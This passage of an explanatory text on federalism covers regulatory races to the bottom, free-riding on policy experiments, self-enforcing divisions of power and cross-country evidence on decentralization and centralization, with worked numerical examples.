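| Stay strict | 0 | −5 |
| Go lax | +1 | −4 |

Each unit does better by going lax, so both end up at −4, although both could have had 0. With s = 0.1, a unit that went lax alone would lose 0.6, so both stay strict even though firms can move just as easily.

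The value of the business matters as much as the spillover. If the business were worth 5, a jurisdiction would gain by going lax even if all the harm stayed at home, because its neighbor would bear the loss of the business. Officials who care more about a new factory than about slow damage to residents' health would also start the race sooner. If they count only half the local harm, the harm they weigh is at most 2, so they always see a gain from going lax.

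A floor at the strict level ends the race because neither unit may go lax, so both stay at 0. The center could instead charge each unit for the harm it exports. A lax unit would then bear the full harm of 4 to gain 3, so it would stay strict. But if the business is worth 5, a unit would go lax despite the charge, while a floor would still keep it strict.

A floor can also do damage. Suppose the strict rule mainly protects established firms and costs each unit 6 in high prices, while still preventing the harm of 4. If both units go lax, each saves 6 and suffers 4, for a net gain of 2. Competition has then pushed them toward a better rule, which a strict floor would have prevented. To tell these two cases apart, the center has to know what the strict rule costs and how much harm it prevents.

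The center also has to enforce the floor. In the first case, with s = 0.5, a unit gains 1 by going lax alone. If the center fines a lax unit 5, it has to catch more than 20% of violations to deter them. *State corroding federalism* uses examples from Russia, China and the United States to describe how competition can undermine this enforcement. Regional governments may attract capital by shielding firms from central tax collectors, bankruptcy courts or regulators. If local officials hide enough violations to cut the detection rate to 10%, the expected fine falls to 0.5, which is less than the gain of 1, and the race resumes.

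Two units that deal with each other for years might avoid the race without a center. Each could stay strict until the other goes lax, then go lax permanently. In the example, a unit that cheats gains 1 once and loses 4 in every later period, so the threat deters cheating if units value a payoff one period later at least 20% as much as the same payoff today. The threat is harder to use with more units, because going lax to punish one cheater also hurts all the others.

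In theory, competition can therefore help or harm. Millimet (2014) complains in *Environmental Federalism* that the debate over which level of government should make environmental rules has relied more on anecdote and intuition than on measured effects.

### Free-riding on experiments

Competition is also supposed to produce new ideas. In 1932 US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try an experiment without risk to the rest of the country. But if the experiment works, other states can copy it without the expense or risk of trying it first, so each has a reason to wait. Rose-Ackerman showed in 1980 how this weakens the incentive for politicians seeking office to try new policies.

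States copy one another's laws. *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (Strumpf, 2002) reports that ten states adopted California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typographical errors. Similarly, if California's frontier AI law turns out well, other states can adopt it without having taken the risk that it would fail.

Suppose a trial costs 0.25 and has a one-in-three chance of producing a policy worth 1 to each of two identical units. A unit on its own would run the trial, since its expected benefit of 0.33 is more than 0.25. If its neighbor is already running one, a second trial helps only when it succeeds and the neighbor's fails, which has a probability of 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.22. The unit therefore prefers to wait, even though the second trial would be worth 0.44 to the two units together, more than its cost of 0.25.

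In Strumpf's model, two regions choose between a policy with a known result and an experimental one in each of two periods. The experimental policy may suit one region better than the other, but its results in the two are correlated, so each region learns something from its neighbor's trial. Each region decides for itself under decentralization, while under centralization one policymaker chooses the same policy for both and takes account of everything they learn.

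If results are strongly correlated across regions, the center experiments more than the regions would on their own. A policy that suits one region probably suits the other, so regions left to themselves would mostly wait for each other to try it. Adding regions also favors the center, because each region has more neighbors to wait for. Having several experimental policies to choose from can reverse the result, because the center can try only one at a time, while a region learns more from trying something new than from repeating its neighbor's trial. These comparisons cover only how much experimenting takes place. More of it does not necessarily leave people better off, and Strumpf finds that a center may experiment too much as well as too little.

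### Callander and Harstad's model

Units can also discourage free-riders by choosing policies that their neighbors would not want to copy. Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, study this possibility with a model of two units, which have different ideal policies on a single scale. The scale might run from a market-based health reform to a redistributive one. The distance between the two ideals is h. Events then take place in three stages:

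1. Each unit chooses a policy, which may or may not be its own ideal.
2. Each decides whether to experiment with that policy. An experiment costs k, and with probability p it succeeds and raises the policy's value by 1 for whoever uses it.
3. Both see the results, and each adopts one of the two policies.

A unit also bears a mismatch loss, which grows at an increasing rate as the policy it adopts moves away from its ideal. The figures below use the square of the distance for this loss, with p = 1/3 and k = 1/4 as in the example of identical units.

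The two units do best together if they move their experiments somewhat toward each other. Each then tries a policy slightly off its ideal, but if its own trial fails, it can copy a success that suits it fairly well. They should stop short of the middle, because moving away from its ideal is a drawback for each unit every time, while copying helps only if exactly one experiment succeeds.

Left alone, units move their experiments apart. Suppose unit A's experiment is close to what B wants. B can then skip its own trial and copy A if A succeeds. A would rather have B run a trial too, since A may fail and want something to copy. So A moves its experiment away from what B wants, past A's own ideal, until B would rather experiment than copy, and B does the same to A.

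The formula behind this is short. Let D be the extra mismatch cost a unit bears if it adopts its neighbor's policy instead of its own. A successful experiment is worth 1 to the unit if the neighbor has failed, and D if the neighbor has succeeded, because the unit no longer has to copy. It therefore experiments if

p(1 − p) + p²D ≥ k

With these numbers, D has to be at least 0.25. If the units' ideal policies are at least 0.5 apart, D is that large when both units try their ideals. If the ideals are less than 0.5 apart, the units have to move their experiments further apart so that both keep experimenting. If the ideals are less than about 0.24 apart, this distortion does more harm than good, and only one unit experiments.

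As a result, similar units can do worse than dissimilar ones. Two units whose ideals are 0.5 apart each get an average payoff of 0.25, while identical units average only 0.21 because one of them does all the experimenting. Callander and Harstad point out that Tiebout's sorting produces this kind of difference between units, though nobody has shown that it produces the right amount.

### Harmonizing after the experiments

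Now suppose both units experiment, and a center then imposes one policy on both. If only one experiment succeeds, the center picks that policy. If both succeed or both fail, it picks the policy closer to the preference of the median voter (the one in the middle of the electorate), whose exact position the units cannot predict. The units are therefore in a tournament where the loser has to live under the winner's policy.

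Once the results are in, such a center does nothing useful. Two units that have both succeeded would each prefer to keep their own policy, and a unit that has failed could copy its neighbor without an order from above. The benefit comes earlier, from the units' knowledge that harmonization is on its way. If the neighbor's experiment fails, a success now brings a unit two rewards. It gets a policy worth 1 more, and it also avoids the risk that the center will impose the neighbor's failed policy. If the neighbor succeeds, the reward is smaller than before, because the unit keeps its own successful policy only half the time. The condition for experimenting becomes

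p(1 − p) + pD/2 ≥ k

If p is below one half, the neighbor is more likely to fail than to succeed, so the first effect outweighs the second. In the example, D now has to be only 0.17 instead of 0.25, and the units don't need to push their experiments as far apart. The median voter also pulls them inward. When the ideals are more than about 0.41 apart, the experiments are closer together than the ideals are.

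The next table applies the formulas to two cases, assuming the units know roughly where the median voter stands. Payoffs are averages per unit.

| | Ideals 0.3 apart: distance between experiments | Payoff | Ideals 0.5 apart: distance between experiments | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Units decide throughout | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Center harmonizes afterwards | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

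When the units' ideals are 0.3 apart, late harmonization recovers about a quarter of what they lose by acting alone. At a distance of about 0.35, the units are equally well off either way. At 0.5, late harmonization makes them worse off than acting alone, even though it brings the experiments closer together, because one unit always ends up with a policy made for the other.

### When late harmonization does worse

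In the basic model, late harmonization can help only if each experiment is more likely to fail than to succeed. With n units, it can help only if each experiment's chance of success is below 1/n, or 2% for the fifty American states. The limit tightens with more units because at least one other experiment will probably succeed, so a unit gains little from adding a success that the center may well discard. Strumpf found that having more units favors the center, but in his model the center runs the experiment itself, while in Callander and Harstad's it only chooses among the units' results.

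Difficulty in copying is another reason to let units choose their own policies. A unit that can capture only part of the value of its neighbor's success has less reason to free-ride, so some secrecy can make both units better off when they decide for themselves. Poor copying does more damage under harmonization, because one unit always has to use the other's policy, at least when an experiment is about as likely to succeed as to fail.

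Payments between units would work better than either arrangement. If a unit has to pay the innovator to copy a successful policy, and the price is high enough, each unit has a reason to develop a policy its neighbor will want to buy. Callander and Harstad prove that at the right price, units reach the best possible outcome on their own. A center that imposes uniformity can never reach it. Governments rarely charge each other for copied laws, but a grant to the first state that makes a policy work would work similarly.

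The case for the center is strongest when units benefit directly from having the same policy, for instance because they can keep improving it together. If that benefit is large enough, late harmonization always does better. This familiar argument for common rules does not depend on the tournament.

Callander's own example is American health reform. Massachusetts introduced near-universal coverage under Governor Mitt Romney, and Congress later built elements of that system into the Affordable Care Act, as Andrews (2015) recounts. The sequence matches the model, but the states had made no commitment to adopt the most successful plan. Congress could also have copied a good idea from a state that never expected it to, so showing that the tournament influenced policy would require evidence that Massachusetts or its rivals considered what Congress might later adopt when they chose their policies.

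The model also assumes that the center will wait until the units have experimented and then harmonize, even though harmonizing no longer helps anyone at that point. If the center steps in early, it has no experiments to choose from, and if the units expect it not to harmonize, they have no reason to compete. Callander and Harstad suggest that if circumstances later change, the center may hand the matter back to the units and start another round, as they think the US federal government did with welfare policy in the 1990s.

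## Models of why a division of powers lasts or fails

A real center, unlike the one in Callander and Harstad's model, could take a power early and keep it. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast, 1997) describes two dilemmas that all federations face: how to prevent the center from overwhelming the states, and how to prevent the states from free-riding on one another. Solving one tends to worsen the other. An army that can defend all the states also makes it harder for any state to resist the center, while a center with no money or troops of its own depends on the states to send them.

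Because no outside authority enforces the bargain between the center and the units, it lasts only if all of them expect to do better by keeping it than by cheating. De Figueiredo and Weingast call such a bargain self-enforcing.

### Riker's party thesis

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1964 that party organization does more than constitutional text to preserve the bargain. If a national legislator needs a state party's nomination and volunteers to keep her seat, voting to strip the state government of its powers would anger the people she depends on. If national leaders instead choose the candidates for governor, the governors have a similar reason to obey them, whatever powers the constitution reserves to the states. Riker called the court the executive's "handmaiden", able to help it centralize power but not to stop it.

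He later wrote that "one can measure federalism by measuring parties" (quoted in Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues, 2019, *Conceptualizing, Measuring, and Theorizing Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations*). He also proposed an index of party centralization for comparing countries. According to reading notes on his 1975 chapter at adambrown.info, a strong governing party made the federal division of powers meaningless in the Soviet Union, in Yugoslavia, and in Mexico under its long-ruling party, the PRI.

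Britain fits the thesis, although it has never had a federal constitution. *A Political Theory of Federalism* (Bednar, Eskridge and Ferejohn, 1999) reports that local elites ran their communities largely without interference from London from about 1690 to 1832. King, Lords and Commons could each block a law, and most members of the Commons served local interests. The French King's Council produced more legislation in an average four months than Parliament did in the whole reign of George I. From about 1830, disciplined parties with national programs gradually replaced the independent members, and local autonomy shrank. Industry and transport also changed in those decades, so the timing alone does not establish that parties were the cause.

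Parties may also protect the units only as a side effect of seeking office. Bednar (2001), in *Federalism, Judicial Independence, and the Power of Precedent*, points out that parties exist to win office and choose their positions accordingly. A state party may therefore support a popular national program even though it takes power from the state's own government.

### A repeated game between states

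As in the race to the bottom, the threat of permanent retaliation can sometimes keep states cooperating without a center. In de Figueiredo and Weingast's simplest model, each of n states pays either 1 or nothing toward a common project. The project multiplies the total by θ, and all the states share the result equally, including those that paid nothing.

With three states and θ = 2, each gains 1 per period if all of them pay. A state that shirks while the other two pay receives 1.33 at no cost, so it gains an extra 0.33. Suppose the others respond by never paying again. The shirker then loses 1 in every later period, and shirking is a mistake if it values a payoff one period later at least 25% as much as the same payoff today. In general, if δ is the value of next period's payoff relative to today's, cooperation can last when

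δ ≥ (n − θ) / (θ(n − 1))

| Number of states | Minimum δ if θ = 2 | Minimum δ if θ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 75% |
| 10 | 44% | 81% |
| 50 | 49% | 83% |

Cooperation is harder with more states, but a low return on the project makes it harder still. The calculation also assumes that every state can see which others contributed. If states can't tell a shirker from an unlucky contributor, they may need a central authority to check.

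### A center that can keep the money

A center can fine states that shirk. As with the floor on lax rules, this works only if the expected fine exceeds what a state gains by shirking, which here is the 1 it would have paid.

Now suppose the center holds the money and can keep some of it. Let x be the share of each contribution that it spends on services, which are worth twice what they cost, and let δ be 90%. A state gets 2x for its payment of 1, so it stays only if x is at least 0.5. The center could keep everything once, after which all the states would leave, or it could keep 1 − x per state in every period. The second option is at least as good for the center only if x is at most 0.9. Any share from 0.5 to 0.9 can therefore last, and each state's net gain per period rises from zero at x = 0.5 to 0.8 at x = 0.9.

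Such a center requires δ to be at least 1/θ, which is higher than any threshold in the same column of the table. So if states can watch one another perfectly, and a center would produce no more with their money than they would, they are better off without one. A center is worth its share only if it catches shirkers the states would miss or produces services more efficiently.

The states can keep their share at 0.9 only by acting together. Suppose the center cuts it to 0.7 in a federation of ten states. Each state still gains 0.4 per period by staying, so none has reason to leave on its own, and the center gains from the cut unless at least eight leave. If half the states regard 0.7 as a breach and the rest would tolerate anything above 0.6, only five leave and the center still gains. The threat to leave is credible in the model because each state expects that, after a breach, the others will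 leave and the center will keep everything.

De Figueiredo and Weingast therefore let the states vote in advance on a cutpoint, the share below which all of them will punish the center. The states choose 0.9, the most they can demand before the center would rather take everything. A constitution can serve this purpose even if nobody enforces it, because each state can see from it what the others will treat as a breach. This argument gives the constitution's text more weight than Riker did. Courts can help in the same way. In 1981, Canada's Supreme Court criticized Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau for trying to bring the constitution under Canadian control without adequately consulting the provinces. As Bednar and colleagues note, the court left enforcement to public opinion and Trudeau's own sense of constitutional duty.

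Units find it harder to agree when a central decision affects them unequally. If Congress preempted state laws on frontier AI, California, New York and Illinois would each lose a statute, while the other states might see no reason to resist.

The states also have to decide how strong to make the center. A stronger center may provide better services, but it can also impose a larger penalty for leaving, for example by threatening force. If a state that leaves loses as much as four periods' contributions, the smallest share it will accept falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and it stays even though it gets back only 0.6 for every 1 it contributes. In the model, states strengthen the center until the next improvement in services is worth no more than the bargaining power they give up. If the center designs the federation instead, it chooses a larger penalty for leaving and keeps more for itself.

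### Encroachment, shirking and burden-shifting

Bednar's *The Robust Federation* (2008) starts from the premise that every government in a union is tempted to exploit it. The center encroaches when it takes over decisions that belong to the units. In Argentina and India, it has gone as far as dismissing provincial legislatures. A unit shirks when it fails to do its part, for instance by not enforcing a common rule. It can also shift burdens onto its neighbors through trade barriers or pollution. Bednar (1997), in *Federalisms*, derives these breaches from governments with identical, selfish preferences, so they do not require deep regional differences.

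Governments can always retaliate by breaking the rules themselves. Retaliation hurts everyone and can escalate, so it is too damaging to use against small breaches. The American states had few other ways to enforce the rules under the Articles of Confederation.

A division of powers also has to work with poor information. In the model in *Valuing Exit Options* (Bednar 2006), no government can see exactly how far another complies. Governments see only an indicator that rises with total cheating but also moves at random, and they punish when it passes a threshold. Small breaches barely affect the indicator, so governments always gain from some cheating.

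In one example, a center and two states each receive 70% of the value of all contributions and keep whatever they hold back. Future payoffs again count at 90%, the indicator is the square of total cheating plus random noise between −1 and 1, and the threshold is 1. If a punishment lowers each government's payoff by 1, each holds back 11% of what it owes, and a punishment occurs about once in 18 periods. If it lowers payoffs by 4, each holds back less than 3%, and a punishment occurs once in 288 periods. Harsher punishments are therefore better in normal times, but a government that can leave may do so when one begins. If 4 is the harshest punishment available, membership is worth 20.6 in normal times, counting all future payoffs, but only 16.6 at the start of a punishment.

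| Total value of leaving | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 16.6 | The threat of leaving is empty, and the union works as well as it can |
| 16.6 to 18.4 | Members have to soften punishments to keep everyone in, so all cheat more and gain less |
| 18.4 to 20.6 | No stable union is possible, though a working one would be better for all |
| Above 20.6 | Members leave and are better off |

Bednar concludes that if a thriving union is better than independence, its members should make exit as costly as possible. In de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, however, costly exit lets the center keep more of the money it collects. This danger doesn't arise in Bednar's model because it treats all governments alike. The advice is therefore safer where something other than exit restrains the center.

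### How weak safeguards cover for one another

Courts, parties, elections and the structure of the central government can each punish or block one offender without much harm to the others. Bednar considers each too mild to deter a major breach on its own, so the threat of retaliation is still needed.

Elections can even encourage encroachment. In an example adapted from Bednar's *Credit Assignment and Federal Encroachment*, voters re-elect a national government only if it delivers a result of at least 8. In its own field it delivers between 6.5 and 7.5, so it is certain to lose if it stays there. In the states' field it delivers only 4 on average, but any result from −2 to 10 is equally likely, partly because voters cannot tell whose work they are judging. Encroaching therefore gives it a one-in-six chance of re-election. If voters required only 6, it would be re-elected by staying in its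 own field and would have no reason to encroach. Elections therefore restrain a government better when it can expect to win without encroaching.

Courts don't need to please voters, but they often depend on the center for their powers. Bednar and colleagues propose dividing power at the center first, for example between separately chosen branches. A divided center has trouble encroaching on the units or punishing judges, so independent judges can police the units. This fails when one party controls every branch, which is also when the units most need a court. Even then, a court that has ruled the same way for years may be able to rule against the center again, because the public's respect for precedent gives the center a reason not to retaliate.

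If three safeguards each miss 40% of encroachments, independently of one another, only 6.4% get past all three. But if each also wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate changes, together they block 14%. Bednar (2008), in *Redundancy*, does not recommend simply adding more safeguards, because members who face too many sanctions may prefer to leave. The 6.4% figure also holds only if the safeguards fail independently, and a disciplined party that wins the presidency and the legislature and then appoints the judges can disable all three at once.

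### Graduated responses to honest mistakes

The states in the first game punished a single breach forever. If honest behavior looks like cheating in 5% of periods, that rule would destroy almost two unions in three within 20 periods. A union that resumed cooperation after one period of punishment would lose only about 5% of its gains. With δ at 90%, this shorter punishment would still deter a shirker in the three-state example, who gains 0.33 now and loses 1 in the next period if caught.

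Mild safeguards allow a weaker first response. Suppose a first alarm leads to a court order, a second in a row to a loss of funds, and a third to retaliation by everyone. Over three periods, an honest unit has a 1 in 8,000 chance of reaching the last step, while a persistent cheater whom the others catch 95% of the time has an 86% chance. These figures assume that mistakes are independent. A unit that has misunderstood a rule will set off the alarm every time, so the first step should include telling it what the rule requires.

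Going through the steps also gives a cheater time. The delay matters little if a state is slow to pay its share, but a central government that has dismissed a provincial legislature may control the next election before anyone reaches the third step.

### What each safeguard requires

| Safeguard | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Divided central government | Branches with different interests and real vetoes | One group controls them all |
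| Elections | Fair votes and voters who know which government did what | The center runs the units' elections, or encroachment is popular |
| Parties | National politicians who depend on local organizations | National leaders choose local candidates |
| Courts | Judges whom the center cannot easily punish | The center captures or ignores them |
| Retaliation | Units with their own resources and a shared view of what counts as a breach | Units depend on the center's money, or disagree |
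| Threat to leave | An exit that the center cannot block or make too costly | Leaving is too costly to be credible, or so attractive that members leave when they should punish |

Several of these can fail together. *Can federalism constrain authoritarianism?* (2026) warns that a center that controls the units' money, their elections or the courts can use the units to carry out authoritarian policies. According to Dardanelli and colleagues, Bednar regards a vibrant federal culture as the best protection against encroachment. However, a designer can't create such a culture by drafting a clause.

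People can coordinate to punish a ruler without elections or a right to secede. In a model by the economist Roger Myerson, a ruler recruits more supporters by organizing them into a court that could bring him down, because they can then trust him to pay what he owes them. The supporters need only a shared understanding of when to turn against him.

Of these safeguards, worker agents usually have only structure, so a designer who wants to limit an orchestrator has to rely mainly on devices such as a gate that the orchestrator cannot override. Members of an international body can often leave, so its founders have to worry more about the middle rows of Bednar's exit table, where the option to leave makes punishment too weak to hold a worthwhile union together.

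## Comparisons of federations across countries and over time

According to Riker's party thesis, local politicians who need a national party for promotion or re-election have a reason to consider how their policies affect the rest of the country. If he is right, giving local governments more money should turn out better in countries with strong national parties, which researchers can check in data. Riker also doubted that a central government could get the same result by appointing local officials, because appointees may stop caring what residents want.

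### Strong parties and appointed officials

In *Decentralization and Political Institutions*, Enikolopov and Zhuravskaya (2006) tested these two predictions on up to 75 developing and transition countries over 25 years, and both held. Decentralization had better effects on economic growth, the quality of government and public services where national parties were stronger. Appointing local politicians instead of electing them did not improve these outcomes.

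In their 2003 draft of *Decentralization and Political Institutions*, which covered up to 95 countries, they explained how they measured each factor. Their measure of decentralization was local governments' share of all public revenue or spending. For party strength they used the average age of the two main governing parties and the main opposition party. They also used the chance that two random members of parliament from the governing parties belong to different parties, on the view that a divided government consists of weak ones. For appointment, they recorded whether each country elected or appointed its provincial executives and its mayors. Their basic equation was

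outcome = a + bP + cD + dPD + controls

where P is party strength and D is decentralization. One more point of D changes the outcome by c + dP, so a positive d means that decentralization does more good, or less harm, where parties are stronger.

The table gives the draft's estimates for developing and transition countries when the local share of revenue rises by 10 percentage points. "Younger" and "older" mean half a standard deviation (roughly ten years) below and above the average party age.

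| Outcome | Younger parties | Older parties |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank indices of government quality | Down by about half a standard deviation | Almost no change |
| Immunization rate | Down 11 percentage points | Down 5 percentage points |
| Infant mortality | Up 0.6 percentage points | Down 0.2 percentage points |
| Economic growth over 25 years | Down more than 30% | Down 2% |

According to the draft's coefficients, the shift helps growth only if the main parties average more than about 36 years old. At the average party age, it lowers 25-year growth by 17%. But when Enikolopov and Zhuravskaya measured party strength by how divided the government was, the same shift raised growth by 30% in the average country. Under both measures, decentralization works better where parties are strong, but its estimated effect on a typical developing country is negative under the first and positive under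 the second.

Neither party age nor undivided government measures party strength very well. Colombia had the oldest parties in the world and a fairly undivided government, yet its party system was among the weakest because the parties did not control who could run under their names. In rich countries, older parties made the results of decentralization worse. Enikolopov and Zhuravskaya suggest that old parties there are a sign of too little competition, which is plausible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

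The result on appointment is less secure than the one on parties because it changed between versions, while the finding on parties held in all of them. In 2003, comparisons between countries suggested that appointment helped, but comparisons within countries over time suggested the opposite, and some of the within-country results depended on including Israel. Enikolopov's 2004 version of *Decentralization and Political Institutions* still reported some evidence for appointment, but by 2006 the paper no longer did.

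Causation is also hard to establish. In the draft, Enikolopov and Zhuravskaya used a country's land area to predict its decentralization, since large countries cost more to run from the center. They had no similar predictor of party strength in their comparisons between countries. They controlled for each democracy's age, but something else that helps parties last could still account for the better results.

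### China and Russia

China looks like a counterexample to Riker's doubts about appointment. Its center appoints local leaders, and its local governments did much to help new firms grow. Russian local governments in the 1990s more often obstructed them through taxes, regulation and corruption. Blanchard and Shleifer (2001), in *Federalism With and Without Political Centralization*, attribute the difference to political centralization. China's center was strong and disciplined enough to make local governments favor growth. The Communist Party promoted governors whose regions did well and dismissed those whose regions did badly, as Bremzen and Zhuravskaya recount in *Incentives of bureaucrats and politicians in a federation*. This is yardstick competition, judged by the center. According to the 2000 version of Blanchard and Shleifer's paper, Russia's center could neither impose its views nor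 set clear rules for sharing the proceeds of growth. Local officials therefore had little reason to resist businesses that wanted to shape policy in their own favor.

Suppose a governor gains 3 a year by protecting an old firm from new competitors, and only 1, through taxes, by letting new firms grow. He protects the old firm. Now suppose the central government dismisses governors of stagnant regions with probability p, and he would lose 8 if dismissed. He lets new firms grow once 8p exceeds 2, so when p is above 25%. He would also do this without any threat if he could keep enough tax revenue to raise his gain from growth above 3. But if central officials had friends in the old firm, they could use the threat of dismissal to make him protect it.

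Revenue could therefore explain the contrast between China and Russia even if the party played no role. Chinese provinces kept most of their additional revenue, as Weingast reported, while a Russian city lost nearly all of its own. A comparison of only two countries cannot separate the two explanations. Bremzen and Zhuravskaya add that the revenue explanation does not explain why China managed to set and enforce good rules when Russia did not.

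The two theories also disagree about the power to dismiss regional leaders. Weingast considers it a defect of Mexican federalism that a president could remove governors, while Blanchard and Shleifer see a similar power as part of why China's system worked. Bremzen and Zhuravskaya infer from the 75-country results that control from above works only if central officials aim at efficient growth, which in general they do not. They call it an unsolved puzzle why Beijing's officials did, especially given how the Soviet Communist Party performed in the 1980s.

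Russia later provided a partial test. In September 2004 President Vladimir Putin announced that the president would appoint regional governors, whom voters had previously elected. Alexeev and Weber, in *Russian Fiscal Federalism*, write that this change and the creation of federal districts substantially increased political centralization but had an ambiguous effect. Zhuravskaya considers Putin's approach at least as harmful as the decentralization of the 1990s. A stronger center was therefore not enough, and Blanchard and Shleifer could answer that the center also has to favor growth. But then the center's aims explain most of the difference, and their comparison takes those aims for granted. China's center has also taken more control since 2013, so the contrast between the two countries describes only one period.

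### Six federations from their founding to 2010

Unlike the work above, *Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations* (Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues, 2019) follows each federation's division of powers from its beginning. It covers six long-lived democracies: Australia, Canada, Germany, India, Switzerland and the United States.

Earlier researchers had mostly relied on financial data, such as local governments' share of public spending. Such data can mislead, because a province that spends a lot has little autonomy if the central government decides how the money is spent. The Regional Authority Index is the most elaborate alternative, but Dardanelli and colleagues point out that its self-rule scores for Canada, Switzerland and the United States do not change from 1950 to 2010, although other scholars describe considerable change.

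Dardanelli and colleagues scored 22 policy fields, from agriculture to transport, on a seven-point scale. A score of 1 means the central government has exclusive control, 4 means it shares control equally with the units (such as states or provinces), and 7 means the units have exclusive control. Each field has one score for making law and another for carrying it out. Five more scores cover money, including how much revenue the units raise themselves and how strict the conditions on central grants are. That makes 49 scores for each federation every ten years, and 3,871 in total.

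| Federation | At the start | Changes in lawmaking |
|---|---|---|
| United States (1789) | Highly decentralized | 89% moved power to the center |
| Switzerland (1848) | Highly decentralized | All moved power to the center |
| Canada (1867) | Fairly centralized | Movement toward the units, then back toward the center; slightly less centralized overall |
| Australia (1901) | Considerably decentralized | All moved power to the center |
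| Germany (1949) | Fairly centralized | More centralized overall, with a very slight reversal after 1980 |
| India (1950) | Fairly centralized | More centralized overall, with a very slight reversal after 1980 |

More than 75% of the changes in lawmaking were of a single point, for example from "almost exclusively" to "predominantly" under the units' control, and large jumps were rare. This closely fits the pattern of centralization creep, and in Bednar's model such small breaches tend to go unpunished. The pace varied, however, with one decade bringing 17 changes of policy score in a single federation and others bringing none. By 2010, the average lawmaking score was about 3 in five of the six federations, meaning that the center predominated, and a full point higher in Canada.

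In most of the six federations, power over lawmaking shifted to the center more than control over money did. American states and Swiss cantons kept considerable control over their revenue but increasingly administered policies that the center had made, so someone looking only at budgets would have missed much of the change. Dardanelli and colleagues warn that if this trend continues, it could eventually threaten federalism as a distinct form of government, though the constituent units still have a good deal of power. In the University of Kent's *Research finds federalism still effective against would-be strongmen like Trump*, Dardanelli notes that some of the most spirited opposition to Donald Trump's policies came from the states rather than Congress.

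Canada began as the most centralized of the four older federations and ended as the least centralized of all six. It has few provinces, most of them large, with strong executives and fairly weak economic ties to one another. Many people in Quebec, the second-largest province, regard Quebec as a nation. Dardanelli and colleagues think these conditions together explain this shift, with Quebec the most important.

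Riker's claim that one can measure federalism by measuring parties holds up less well here than his prediction about the results of decentralization. Australia and Canada fit the claim, but Switzerland and the United States centralized heavily even though their parties were less national. When India's party system became much less national, power did not return to the states to the same degree. Strong parties may help decentralized governments work well and still be a poor predictor of which way power will move. This test is rough because no long-run data existed on how national the parties were, so Dardanelli and colleagues had to estimate it.

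### Federations that moved between democracy and dictatorship

*Authoritarianism, democracy and de/Centralization in federations* (Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues, 2023) extends the scoring to Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and Pakistan, with yearly scores up to 2020. Because dictators often abolish elected provincial governments, it also scores how freely constituent units chose their own institutions and leaders.

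All five federations became more centralized in lawmaking over their lifetimes, with the average score falling by 2.38 points in Argentina but only 0.36 in Pakistan. However, they moved in clearer cycles than the older democracies, and all five became less centralized in policy between 1970 and 2020.

Dictators centralized in some cases and decentralized in others. Nigeria's military government of 1966–78 took many powers from the states, while Argentina's regime of 1955–57 gave powers back to the provinces after the interventionist rule of Juan Perón. Under both kinds of regime, governments that wanted the state to direct development tended to centralize, while those that favored free markets tended to decentralize.

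A change of regime had its largest effect on whether units had elected governments. Scores on that measure often jumped from 7 to 1 or back, while scores for policy and finance changed much less. A province could therefore keep much of its role in running schools but lose the right to choose who governed it. An average over 22 policy fields would not show that loss, so anyone watching for creeping centralization also has to check who picks the units' leaders.

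Threats of secession have had opposite effects on centralization. Quebec's seems to have held it back in Canada, while those of Biafra in Nigeria and Bangladesh in Pakistan encouraged it. Dardanelli and colleagues suggest that this may be because those two led to war. A unit's threat to leave can protect it or end in disaster, depending on whether the center is willing to fight.

Ten of the eleven federations had more centralized lawmaking at the end of the record than at the beginning. But lawmaking has become at least slightly less centralized in seven of them: Germany and India since 1980, and the five later cases since 1970.

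Centralization may be less common than these cases suggest, because Dardanelli and colleagues chose federations that had lasted. Their sample does not include Yugoslavia, which broke up. If weak centers make a breakup more likely, surviving federations will show more centralization than federations in general. A federation that starts near 7 on the scale also has little room to move except down, which helps explain why the United States and Switzerland centralized more than Germany and India did. Starting points cannot explain everything, because Swiss lawmaking kept centralizing long after it had room to move back.

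### Can a constitution prevent creep?

Several constitutional devices are supposed to protect a federation's units. Dardanelli and colleagues checked the main ones against their first six cases and found no significant evidence that any of them does so.

| Device that should protect the units | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Units hold all powers the constitution does not assign | Australia, Switzerland and the United States have this rule and centralized heavily; Canada lacks it and did not |
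| Voters must approve constitutional changes | Australia and Switzerland require this and were among those that centralized most |
| Legislature and executive are separate | Switzerland and the United States centralized heavily; parliamentary Canada did not |
| The federation has few units, which can coordinate more easily | Australia has the fewest of the six and centralized heavily |
| Each level administers its own laws | Australia and the United States started close to this model and centralized heavily |

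They conclude that institutions influence how power shifts but have little effect on the direction or size of the shift. Economic integration and people's attachment to the federation or to their own unit matter more. This is a reason to doubt that a well-drafted clause will stop gradual shifts of power, though there are several possible replies.

Six countries are too few to test this many devices. Canada is the only one that avoided centralization, and it differs from the others in several ways, almost any of which could be the cause. A device might also work only in combination with something else. Dardanelli and colleagues think that having few units helped Canada, and that its parliamentary system helped provincial leaders bargain with the center. The later cases don't settle whether having few units helps. Pakistan has the fewest units of the five and centralized least, but Nigeria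 centralized fastest when it had only 12 and later 19 states, well before it reached its present 36.

All six countries also have a constitution that the center cannot change alone, so the comparison is between federal constitutions and can't show what would have happened without one. Countries did not receive their devices at random, either. Units that fear the center most are likely to demand the strongest protection, and they tend to start with the most power to lose. That alone could make strong protection appear alongside heavy centralization.

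Dardanelli and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring is partly subjective. They rated their own confidence in each score and had outside experts check the results. Most changes were of one point, so a small difference in judgment could create or erase one. But random errors would go in both directions, so they can't easily explain why every change in Australian and Swiss lawmaking went toward the center. It would be a more serious problem if the scorers and the experts shared a belief that federations centralize.

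Constitutional design may also have some influence through the courts. Judges' views on federalism strongly influenced how the federations of Australia, Canada and the United States changed. A constitution cannot dictate those views, but it can determine who appoints the judges, a device the comparison did not include. Appointment rules may have only a modest effect, because courts seldom stray far from public opinion and the wishes of elected majorities.

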